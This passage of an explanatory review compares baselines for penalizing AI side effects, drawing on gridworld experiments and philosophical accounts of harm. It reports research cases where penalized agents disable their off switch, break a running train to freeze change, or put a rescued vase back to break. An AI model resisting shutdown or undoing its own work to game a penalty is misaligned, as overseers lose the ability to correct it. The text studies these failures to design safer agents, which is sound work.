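It then chooses the $\theta$ that makes the present room most likely. An intact vase is good evidence that Alice dislikes broken ones, but an intact carpet is very little evidence of whether she likes walking on it, because it would look the same either way.

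In small simulated rooms, the method did some things that no penalty for change could. One room had apple trees and a basket that already held two apples, and the robot had no instructions. It inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and continued the harvest. Under the penalties that Shah and colleagues tested for comparison, the robot left the apples on the trees.

The method also failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot learned nothing about the vase and walked through it. Both penalties protected this vase, since they did not depend on what Alice had done. The mistake depended on the robot knowing where Alice had started. If she might have started anywhere, some of her possible routes would have passed the vase. In another room, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run,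 but also that she didn't want batteries, because either preference would have left the room in nearly the same state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the approach to more complex simulations by working backwards from the observed state, and concluded that information from that state cannot completely replace other ways of specifying a reward.

So the starting state is useful evidence about what people value. A designer who uses it as a baseline makes the stronger assumption that every departure from it is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a penalty for large changes as a coarse approximation of what people want from their surroundings. The approximation is least accurate where people want things to keep changing.

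### Keeping a train in place by breaking it

In one of Shah and colleagues' rooms, a toy train ran around a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. They penalized one robot for any difference between the room's current features and its original ones. These features included the train's position, which changed at every step while the train was running. The robot immediately broke the train, which stopped its position from changing.

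This is interference. The penalty counted changes that were happening anyway as well as those the robot caused, so the robot could reduce it by stopping the world. By the same logic, an agent that had to keep a portfolio close to 1,000 euros in a rising market would sell everything on the first day. An agent organising a shared folder would have a reason to reverse the edits that colleagues made while it worked. Naiff and Goel drop the starting state from their review at this point because, they argue, nobody would want so much stagnation in the real world.

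Krakovna and colleagues expected Shah and colleagues' algorithm to interfere as well, because it also relies on the starting state. But in the train room it steered around both the train and the vase. It gave no weight to the train's position because that position didn't help explain how the room had come to look as it did. This is only one toy example, and the researchers chose the relevant features by hand. Still, it suggests that interference comes from treating the starting state as a target, and that an agent can learn from that state without doing so.

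### A world in which the agent never started

Comparing with inaction removes the agent's incentive to interfere with changes that would have happened anyway, because the baseline already includes them. Shah and colleagues think their observation about the starting state explains the inaction baseline's appeal. If people have already arranged the world to suit them, an agent is more likely to spoil it by acting than by doing nothing.

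In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) gave an early version of this baseline, with a very powerful AI in mind. They compare against a world where the AI never switches on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If $X$ means that the signal arrives and $\neg X$ that it doesn't, the AI's impact is the difference between what one should expect of the world given $X$ and given $\neg X$.

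A literal comparison would be useless, since switching on a machine rearranges particles, and those differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each possible world $w$ by a long list of measurements, $V_w$. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these, so that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some. One of their proposed penalties is the largest change in the probability of any such list:

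$$R = \max_{w} \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|.$$

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the baseline, the world given $\neg X$, would probably still contain the AI, because the people in charge would try again if the signal failed. They also acknowledge that an AI may be unable to have a low impact if people notice its activity, because news of what it did could affect economic policy or later AI research. They therefore suggest sealing the AI off so that nobody can see whether it is running.

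Later researchers mostly switched to the no-op version defined above, in which the agent is present and running but does nothing. This version is easier to simulate, but an idle agent can still affect its environment. In SafeLife, a game that Wainwright and Eckersley built for testing agents, the agent freezes the cells around it, so that they neither die nor come to life. Even an agent that stood still for the whole game would leave the board slightly different from how it would have been with no agent.

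In both versions, the agent's success also counts as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. An AI required to keep the world close to how it would have been without the AI would refuse to aim a laser at the asteroid. To avoid this, they propose using two AIs, each of which supplies one coordinate for the laser and has an objective that counts only worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can give the right coordinate and still expect to have little impact.

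### The gridworld experiment

Krakovna and colleagues proposed their penalty for side effects in 2018. A later revision of the paper added more baselines and the measure by Turner and colleagues. The revision's experiment became a standard reference for what each baseline does. It used gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares, each built to expose one kind of bad behaviour.

The first world is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt, so any interference must come from the penalty or from chance.

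The second world also has a belt, but it carries a vase that will break at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off, and the 20-step episode leaves plenty of time afterwards. The third is the box world described earlier, where the agent should push the box aside and not into a corner.

Krakovna and colleagues crossed three baselines with three deviation measures. The baselines were the starting state, inaction, and the stepwise inaction baseline, which skips only the latest action. All three measures depend on what the agent can still bring about, and two of them use a quantity called reachability. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

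$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps needed to get from $x$ to $y$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. With $\gamma_r$ at 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95. This is the discounted version. With $\gamma_r$ at 1, the undiscounted version, distance doesn't matter, and in a world without chance the reachability is 1 if the agent can ever get there and 0 if it can't.

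**Unreachability** measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

**Relative reachability** asks how much harder it has become to reach states in general, averaged over all the states $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\big).$$

Suppose an agent could reach all ten of a world's states from the baseline but can now reach only seven. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is 0.3, and the unreachability penalty is 1 if the baseline state is among the three lost states and 0 otherwise.

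**Attainable utility**, the measure by Turner and colleagues, replaces states with $m$ possible goals, each with its own reward function:

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big| V_j(s'_t) - V_j(s_t) \big|.$$

$V_j(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if it pursued goal $j$. As written here, relative reachability counts only decreases and attainable utility counts all changes, but Krakovna and colleagues tried both measures both ways. Together with the two kinds of discounting, this made eight versions of the measures for each baseline. (They left out undiscounted attainable utility because the calculation did not settle.)

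The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, exploring less over time and not at all in the last 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues scored them with a performance function hidden from the agents, where 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the bad one, and averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. For each penalty, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best. Failures are therefore more informative than passes, because a fail means that none of the eight weights worked, while a pass means only that at least one did.

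With the starting-state baseline, agents using the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties scored 0 in the restaurant. Both took the sushi off the belt because the person eating it would put every state with uneaten sushi out of reach, while saving it kept some of those states available. An agent with no penalty did better, scoring 0.8, because it usually happened to leave the sushi alone.

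Unreachability passed the same test with the same baseline, but only because an agent with no penalty would have passed too. The agent could never get back to the starting state, whatever it did with the sushi, so the penalty was at its maximum of 1 at every step. Since every option took equally long, the penalty subtracted the same amount from each and didn't change which was best. The same weakness made unreachability fail in the box world.

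All penalties with the starting-state baseline did well in the vase world, where the agent's task was to prevent a change, which the baseline also encourages. Taking the sushi off the belt requires the same physical movement as taking the vase off, and only what people want makes the first interference and the second the task.

With the inaction baseline, agents passed the sushi test under every penalty, but several failed the vase test by putting the rescued vase back on the belt and letting it break. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so the baseline contains a broken vase. After rescuing the vase and collecting its reward of 50, the agent is still penalized at every step for the difference from the baseline. A smaller penalty weight would not help, because no reward is left to outweigh the penalty.

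The results for the inaction baseline are below. The last column comes from a further test that Turner and colleagues designed, in which the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal.

| Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | pass | pass | fail | pass |
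| Relative reachability, discounted, decreases only | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decreases only | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, discounted, decreases only | pass | mixed | pass | fail |
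| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Undiscounted relative reachability passed the vase test when it counted only decreases. An agent holding an intact vase can still break it, so it can reach everything it could have reached from the baseline. The penalty is therefore zero, and there is nothing to offset. If the measure counts all changes, it penalizes the agent for being able to reach states with an intact vase, which is an increase over the baseline. If the measure is discounted, it penalizes the agent slightly because the broken vase is a few steps away instead of already there, and any penalty above zero gives the agent a reason to offset. The mixed result for attainable utility is probably an accident of incomplete learning, according to Krakovna and colleagues.

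Counting only decreases does worse in the last column because, as Turner and colleagues explained, it doesn't penalize the abilities an agent keeps by avoiding a shutdown. So the feature that stops the agent from breaking the vase also leaves it free to prevent its own shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues add that this result depends on how the test represents shutdown and doesn't hold in another test where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

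No row of the table passes all four tests, and neither does any penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline. With that baseline, the agent left the off switch alone under every penalty, but it failed the box test under unreachability and the sushi test under the other two measures. Only the stepwise inaction baseline avoided both interference and offsetting with every measure, though Krakovna and colleagues did not test it on the off switch.

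In the portfolio example, offsetting would look odd to the user. Suppose the agent has brought the portfolio to 900 euros, while an untouched one would be worth 800, and has collected its reward for the trades. If the penalty counts all changes in euros, the extra 100 is a deviation, and the easiest way to remove it is to lose the user's money. In a real deployment, undoing a change could also hurt people who had no part in the task. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing a change long afterwards may do severe harm, because others have made decisions that depend on the change.

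### When there is no single "what would have happened"

Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of inaction, which was easy to supply in worlds with a few squares and one moving object. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) contrasts such gridworlds, which have one immediate side effect per level, with SafeLife, where there are many possible side effects and chaos unfolds over time.

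SafeLife takes place in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules based on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent adds or removes cells to build some patterns and clear away others, with fragile neutral patterns nearby. Some levels contain a spawner, which keeps creating new cells at random. One extra cell can change the whole region around it within a few steps, so two runs without any agent may end quite differently. If a designer uses one of these runs as the baseline, the agent is penalised for meaningless differences from it.

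Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare distributions. They let the game run without the agent up to the time of interest, then record the next 1,000 states. They do the same after a run with the agent. For each square, they calculate how often it contained each type of cell, which gives two maps of average density. They measure the side effect as the earth-mover distance between the maps, which is roughly the least shifting needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much moves and how far. The averages hardly change if the agent disturbs a region that was constantly changing anyway, but they change more if it destroys a delicate oscillating pattern that never grows back.

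Even this measure is noisy. Two sets of 1,000 states, both without an agent, differ by about 10 percent of the average number of randomly changing cells. The method also assumes that one long run visits the possible states about as often as many separate runs would. That is reasonable on a board of 26 by 26 squares, but a market or an office doesn't settle into a repeating pattern that someone can sample 1,000 times. Wainwright and Eckersley intend the measure only for testing agents, and they describe the choice of a baseline for training as very much an unsolved problem.

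Chaos raises a question about responsibility as well as computation. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is enormous compared with the world in which the AI never started, yet it seems wrong to call the breakfast high-impact, because many trivial things could have decided such a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest judging impact by the changes one could have predicted beforehand.

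Lindner and colleagues develop this into a proposal. The agent would compare the probability of each state given its own actions with the probability given the baseline's, averaging over every outside disturbance, rather than compare two particular courses of events. In 2021 they knew of no penalty that worked this way. More capable agents have a greater need for one. An agent that predicts poorly cannot tell that making breakfast will alter the weather next month, but one with an excellent model of physics can, so an ordinary inaction baseline would penalize it heavily for almost anything it did. It would then either do nothing or, if the penalty had a lower weight, stop distinguishing a change in the weather from a hurricane.

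### Taking over a moving car

Even a perfectly predictable inaction baseline may be a disaster. Comparing with never having acted avoids the highway problem if the car starts out parked, since it stays parked until someone starts it. But Lindner and colleagues point out that the agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. If the agent does nothing from that moment, the car will probably crash. The crash becomes the baseline, so the agent receives a penalty for keeping the car on the road.

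If the agent is present but takes only no-ops, nobody is steering. If it had never been switched on, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's version of inaction, the driver would presumably have noticed and kept hold of the wheel. For a task that a person would otherwise have done, their version seems closer to what people mean by "without the agent", but it is harder to compute because it requires predicting what that person would have done.

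### Worse off than before

The starting-state baseline has a counterpart in philosophy, the temporal account of harm, under which a person is harmed if they are worse off than they were before. Most philosophers dismiss this account because of cases like one that Unruh discusses. A doctor gives a terminally ill patient, whose health is deteriorating rapidly, a drug that relieves some of the suffering and slightly slows the decline. The patient is still worse off afterwards than before, so the account seems to imply that the doctor did harm.

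Unruh replies that the account explains what it is to suffer harm, and that harming someone is a separate matter. The patient does suffer harm, because the illness is making them worse, but it doesn't follow that the doctor harmed them. This distinction also explains interference well. Comparing with the starting state correctly shows that something has got worse, but problems arise when a designer attributes the whole change to the agent, as in the falling market.

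In *What it means for an event to harm*, Yan Kai Zhou's causal account supplies the missing condition that the event must cause the worsening, but deliberately leaves open which theory of causation is correct. A person can judge causation by common sense, but a designer has to program a test for it, and the obvious test is to simulate what would have happened without the agent. That would bring back the inaction baseline as a way to assign responsibility for a loss measured from the starting state.

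Comparing with how things were before an action can also miss the harm of delaying a recovery. Suppose a patient is about to recover and a doctor gives a drug that delays the recovery. The patient is no worse off than when the doctor arrived. Unruh answers that the patient is worse off than before falling ill, and that the doctor makes this harm more severe by prolonging it. That answer doesn't work for an agent's starting-state baseline, which excludes anything before the agent started. If an agent took over a user's accounts during a temporary freeze and kept them frozen for another month, there would be no deviation from the starting state.

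A patient born with a painful condition may never have been better off than they are now. Unruh concludes from such cases that the temporal account is incomplete. In the resulting hybrid account, a person suffers harm if they are badly off in absolute terms or if their well-being is lower than it was. The second part covers a professor who loses a few IQ points but remains highly intelligent. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* defends the account against critics who argue that it wrongly counts the ending of temporary benefits as a harm and fails to count death as one.

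### Worse than nothing

The inaction baseline corresponds to Daniel Immerman's account in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, which holds that a person harms someone by leaving them worse off than if the person had done nothing at all. In Immerman's main example, a man in a rage chokes a philosopher, whom he would have dismembered if anger management classes had not helped him restrain himself. The choking is plainly a harm, and Immerman's account explains why: if the man had done nothing, the philosopher would have been fine. The counterfactual comparative account, which compares an act with what would have happened without it, has trouble with this case because the choking left the philosopher better off than dismemberment would have.

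The account also separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. In a standard example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing, so Batman hasn't harmed him. If Batman instead gives Robin the clubs and then takes them back, Immerman thinks our intuitions conflict and the account can accommodate both sides. Batman's actions as a whole do no harm because they leave Robin where he was, but the last action does harm when taken alone. Offsetting has the same structure. An agent that rescues a vase and then returns it to the belt leaves things as they would have been if it had done nothing, and its penalty reflects only that overall comparison.

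Immerman's account also has the same difficulty as the moving car case. Someone who adopts a dog and neglects it seems to leave it no worse off than if they had done nothing, since neglect is a way of doing nothing. Immerman accepts that this counts as failing to benefit the dog, but says it may still be very bad, partly because the owner takes on an obligation and then doesn't meet it. That is a reasonable position in ethics, but it means that a penalty based on inaction would need a separate rule about the duties an agent has accepted.

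A similar gap appears when several agents act. Two gangsters from rival organisations have orders to kill the same politician, and each knows the other will do it if he does not. Whichever one fires, the politician is no worse off than if that gangster had done nothing. Immerman points out that other comparative accounts do no better here, and suggests considering a group's actions together and asking whether the victim would have been better off if neither had acted. Armstrong and Levinstein noticed the same risk with AIs, since several might have a large impact together even if none does alone. They proposed making each AI indifferent to the others, which they called a patch.

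In an earlier reply to Immerman, the philosophers Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg imagined Batman asking Catwoman, a golf expert, which clubs to buy for Robin. She recommends an excellent set, but if she had said nothing, Batman would have bought an even better one by accident. Immerman's account implies that her advice harmed Robin, which seemed wrong to Johansson and Risberg. They have since softened this objection. Batman was already on his way to buying the better set, so it is at least defensible to say that Catwoman made Robin worse off by interrupting him. An AI adviser would be in Catwoman's position if its sound advice turned out worse than the lucky guess the user would otherwise have made.

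Johansson and Risberg's new objection, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025), is harder to answer. A man kicks someone very hard while singing them a nice song. If the kick lowers the victim's well-being by 10 units and the song raises it by 4, the victim is 6 units worse off than if the man had done nothing, so on Immerman's account the singing harmed them. If the kick instead lowers it by 4 and the song raises it by 10, the account implies that the kick was harmless. Both verdicts are absurd. Immerman's answer to the golf clubs case doesn't help, because the kick and the song happen at the same moment, so there is no last action to consider separately.

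Johansson and Risberg try several repairs and reject them. One is to compare the singing with a world in which the man neither sings nor does anything else in its place. That works if he would still have kicked the victim. But he might only want to show off his multitasking, and do nothing if he couldn't do both at once. The singing then counts as harmful again. Another repair is to count the singing as harmful if the victim would have been worse off had the man only sung than had he done nothing. This gives the right answer for the song and the kick, but not when someone injects two chemicals that are painful alone and very pleasant together. Each injection would count as a harm, although the person receiving both enjoys the result.

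The one version that survives applies only to a person's total effect on someone, which is harmful if the other person would have been better off had the first done nothing. Johansson and Risberg find this disappointing, since philosophers mostly want to know what makes a particular event harmful. The limitation matters less for an AI agent, because it is useful to know whether a user would have been better off without the agent. Suppose the agent places two trades at the same instant, and one gains 150 euros while the other loses 50. The user is 100 euros better off than if the agent had done nothing, which is a fair measure of whether the agent was worth using. But that total doesn't show the user that the second trade was a mistake.

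## Comparing with the present moment or with skipping the latest action

A designer can find out which trade lost money by having the agent judge each action as it takes it. The present-state baseline compares the result of an action with the world just before it. The stepwise inaction baseline compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The portfolio in the falling market ended at 900 euros after its last trade. For that trade, the present-state baseline is 940 euros and the stepwise inaction baseline is 930 euros.

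Both baselines update as the agent acts, so an old change stops counting against it. This removes the incentive to undo finished work, but damage the agent has set in motion can also become part of the baseline before it happens.

### The world just before the action

The present-state baseline is

$$s'_t = s_{t-1}.$$

The agent has just observed this state, so it doesn't need to simulate anything. Of all the baselines, this one is closest to the usual meaning of "status quo" in prospect theory.

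In the portfolio, however, this comparison doesn't separate the 10 euros lost to the market during the last step from the 30 lost on the trade, so it allows a milder form of interference. In the room with the toy train, an agent that had to keep the train close to its position one step earlier would receive a small penalty at every step while the train ran, and it could end the penalties by breaking the train.

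Alex Turner rejected this baseline for a different reason in the comments on Krakovna's 2020 forum post. A reader had suggested comparing each possible next state with the current one, arguing that killing a pedestrian is a bigger change from the present than braking. Turner liked the idea and wrote that he often came back to it, but he thought it would give an agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown.

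Suppose the deviation measure tracks how long the agent can keep running. Each future step counts as 1, discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step, which totals 250 if the agent can run forever. If people switch the agent off, the total falls to 0. When the reference point is the present moment, accepting shutdown counts as a change of 250, while disabling the off switch counts as no change. Counting only decreases wouldn't help, because being switched off is a decrease.

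A baseline of doing nothing can reverse the comparison. If people are about to switch the agent off and it does nothing, it ends up switched off, so accepting shutdown matches the baseline and disabling the switch is a large deviation from it.

### Skipping only the latest action

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in 2019. With $T_{\varnothing}$ again standing for one time step in which the agent takes the no-op, it is

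$$s'_t = T_{\varnothing}(s_{t-1}).$$

At each step, the agent compares the observed result of its action with the result it calculates for a no-op from the same starting state, and it receives a penalty for the difference. The next comparison starts from the resulting state, which includes the effects of everything the agent has done so far.

The vase on the conveyor belt shows why this removes offsetting. Suppose the difference between an intact vase and a broken one carries a penalty of 1, and ten steps remain after the agent rescues the vase. Under the inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 1 at each of those steps unless it puts the vase back on the belt. Under the stepwise baseline, it receives a single penalty of 1 for the rescue. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe and adds no penalty, while putting the vase back would be a new change and add another penalty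 of 1.

Turner and colleagues combined this baseline with their attainable utility measure and called the result attainable utility preservation. They treat reward design as a repeated exchange in which designers specify a reward, watch how the agent responds and correct the reward. A correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed something that the corrected goal requires. Nobody knows the correct goal in advance, so the agent tries to preserve its ability to pursue many different goals. Spilled paint, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor.

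For each auxiliary goal $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ now and pursued that goal as well as possible afterwards. The penalty compares this with doing nothing now:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|.$$

Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the no-op values, so that it doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and subtract it from the task reward with a weight $\beta$:

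$$r(s,a) - \beta \, \frac{\text{penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 if the agent waits, and an action would change both values to 7. The changes add up to 3 + 1 = 4, and dividing by the total of 16 gives a penalty of 0.25. With Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67, this subtracts about 0.17 from the task reward.

They generated 30 auxiliary goals at random and tested the agent in five gridworlds. It had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five tests. It failed at least one when the researchers replaced the stepwise baseline with the starting state or inaction, or counted only decreases. In the crate test, as few as five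 random goals were enough. This supports the idea that actions that damage one goal tend to damage others too.

### Damage that arrives later

In its simplest form, the baseline misses delayed effects. Krakovna's example is an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is falling but intact, and if the agent had done nothing, it would still be intact in the agent's grip. When the vase hits the ground a few steps later, the baseline starts from a world in which the vase is already falling, so the vase breaks there too. If the comparison only covers whether the vase is intact or broken, there is no difference at any step.

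Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows if the agent does nothing more. The agent runs one simulation from the state its action produced and another from the state that skipping the action would have produced. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalized for the damage when it lets go.

Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead take an average over the whole future. If $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ by some standard $x$, and $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops, the rollout value is

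$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x(s^{(k)}).$$

Suppose the standard gives 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A vase that breaks after three steps lowers the rollout value by $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, while one that breaks after 30 steps lowers it by only about 0.04. The formula therefore counts slow damage, but gives it very little weight at this discount rate.

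Rollouts can also affect whether an agent disables its off switch. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that people will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Without a rollout, the values for doing nothing now assume that the agent will pursue each auxiliary goal from the next step on, which it could do by disabling the switch then. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore 1, instead of the 250 that a comparison with actual shutdown would give at their discount rate. The version of their agent that learned without a model, and so without rollouts, disabled the switch at every penalty weight that let it finish a task.

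A rollout in which the agent takes no further action can also be misleading. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing in such a rollout, so it is penalized for a fall it would easily have avoided. They suggest simulating what the agent would really do next.

### The open door and the red light

Krakovna's post is mainly about a problem that inaction rollouts don't solve. Suppose an agent has to go to the store and opens the front door to leave the house. In the version Lindner and colleagues describe, wind will come through the open door and knock over a vase. The rollout includes this, so the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. From then on, doing nothing would leave the door open and let the vase break. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

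In the more serious example, an agent drives along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian crossing ahead. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving by default. In the rollout from that moment, the car hits the pedestrian, so the agent is penalized for the death when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Near the light, doing nothing means driving through, so driving through adds no further penalty and braking counts as the deviation.

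If the death counts as 10 and everything else as 0, the total penalties are as follows.

| Penalty | Agent drives through | Agent stops, then drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, decreases only | 10 | 10 |
| Stepwise inaction, all changes | 10 | 20 |
| Inaction, measured once at the end | 10 | 0 |

Stopping also takes time, so the agent does not stop under either stepwise penalty. The inaction baseline gets this case right because it is still a world in which the car never set off and the pedestrian is alive.

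Stuart Armstrong replied that the example showed a need for more information about what things mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon that flies off the road is fine. Krakovna disagreed, saying that the deviation measure should make the pedestrian count for more than the pigeon, and that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up. A better measure would raise the 10 in the table without lowering the penalty for stopping.

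### When an agent should undo its own effects

Krakovna describes this as a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Resetting the reference point at each step stops the agent from putting the vase back on the belt, but for the same reason it gives the agent no reason to brake.

In the portfolio example, the stepwise differences are +130 for the earlier trades and −30 for the last one, which add up to +100, the difference from inaction. In a world without chance, the stepwise differences always add up to the difference from inaction if every comparison runs to the same end point, because the result of each action becomes the baseline for the next. But a penalty doesn't let increases offset decreases. Counting only decreases gives 30, and counting all changes gives 160.

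A designer could refund a penalty whenever the agent reversed the change that caused it. The agent would then close the door and stop at the light. It would also put the rescued vase back on the belt, because this also brings the world closer to how it would have been without the agent.

The agent needs a way to tell these cases apart. According to Krakovna, undoing an effect is wrong if the effect is part of the task's purpose, and otherwise it can be right. The rescue was meant to keep the vase intact. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, and nobody wanted the draught. Lindner and colleagues propose expressing this distinction with a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would leave alone whatever the completed task causes and could undo the rest. This requires a causal graph of the agent's surroundings and a task with a definite end. They leave tasks without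 a definite end as an open problem.

The distinction seems natural to a user. Someone who asks an agent to update a website would be annoyed if it restored the old text afterwards, and just as annoyed if it left the site in maintenance mode.

### Two repairs

Krakovna prefers to go back to the inaction baseline and change the task reward. The designer rewards the agent at every step at which the vase is safe, rather than once for taking it off the belt. If the reward is 1 per step and the penalty is 0.5, the agent gains by leaving the vase off the belt. If the penalty is 2, the agent never rescues the vase. Either way, it doesn't rescue the vase and then break it. Krakovna thinks it is reasonable to rely on the reward for this, because designers only have to specify what they want done, not everything the agent should leave alone.

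Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harmful effects of the finished state. They also argue that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after the work is done has a new reason to avoid being switched off. This last objection is awkward because Turner rejected the present-state baseline over the same danger of shutdown avoidance.

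The other repair keeps the ordinary reward and resets the baseline whenever the agent receives it. Between rewards, the agent compares its results with what would have happened had it done nothing since the last one. When it is rewarded for the rescue, a safe vase becomes the new default, so it has no reason to put the vase back. On the way to the store it hasn't yet received a reward, so the door is still closed in the baseline and the agent has a reason to close it. The agent also needs a rollout at each reset, because otherwise it could drop a vase just before collecting its reward and never be penalized for it.

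This works only if rewards are rare and mark real completion, as Krakovna acknowledges. Designers often add small rewards for progress to make learning easier. An agent that received one at every step would reset its baseline at every step, which amounts to using stepwise inaction again. For tasks with clear stages, though, the fix matches how people divide up responsibility. A plumber can leave the water off during the job but should turn it back on before sending the bill.

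*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes giving the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out tasks that people might give it later. An agent that might later be given a task involving the vase then has a reason to keep the wind out.

### When doing nothing means a crash

In the revised version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a different weakness of the stepwise baseline. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means leaving the road, so the baseline is always a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it.

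The inaction baseline has this problem only if the agent takes over a car that is already moving, while a stepwise baseline has it on every trip, because each comparison starts from a moving car. The same could happen to an agent that runs a server. Skipping one step in a routine procedure might take the whole system down, and almost any lesser fault looks harmless by comparison.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default than doing nothing, but say such defaults are hard to define without knowing the task. In the 2020 discussion, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen, and comparing the agent with it at each step. The designer would then have to decide what is normal, a decision the no-op was supposed to avoid.

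### Paying to give up an option

Armstrong also criticized the stepwise penalty for being time-inconsistent. He means that an agent would give up some reward now to limit its own later choices, as a person might lock away their phone before starting work.

In a small invented case of the same kind, a robot gets a reward of 30 for crossing a room, and its only auxiliary goal is to press a red button located halfway across. Its ability to press the button is worth 10 at the start, 30 beside the button and 10 at the far side. The penalty counts all changes in this value with a weight of 1.

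| Plan | Penalties | Reward minus penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the room | 20 + 20 | −10 |
| Permanently disable its ability to press the button, then cross | 10 + 0 + 0 | 20 |

The robot does best by disabling itself first. None of these plans involves pressing the button, so the robot gains only a smaller penalty for walking past it. The penalty also becomes less informative, because the robot could then smash the button without losing any ability that the measure still counts.

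Armstrong first made this argument against the stepwise baseline, but in a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, he traced the inconsistency to the measure rather than to resetting the baseline at each step. The penalty depends on the best the agent could do with the actions open to it, so the agent can change the penalty by removing actions. The starting-state and inaction baselines have the same flaw when a designer combines them with such a measure. A measure that compared only the state of the room would mostly avoid it.

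He added "kinda" to that conclusion because a designer can also describe the disabled robot as having all its actions in a world where pressing does nothing. Under that description the robot is formally consistent, but it still brings about the same situation. One reader proposed having something outside the agent calculate the penalty as if the agent had all its original abilities. That would block the trick in the table, provided the agent could not influence the calculation.

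### People adapt more slowly

People's reference points move too. A user who has watched a portfolio fall from 1,000 to 940 euros over several months may think of 940 as what they have, and experience a final drop to 900 as a loss of 40. The present-state baseline matches that user's view fairly well.

An agent's baseline shifts faster than a person's reference point. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a person who learns that an expected 100 dollars won't arrive still feels the loss five minutes later. An agent's baseline moves after a single time step, which may last a fraction of a second. Nobody watching the car approach the crossing would accept that the collision had become the normal course of events just because the car was already moving.

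The moving baseline can lead to a larger penalty for gradual losses than a person would give. If the penalty is proportional to the loss, an agent that loses the user one euro a day for a hundred days receives the same total penalty as one that loses a hundred euros at once. A user who adapts along the way may hardly notice the daily losses.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

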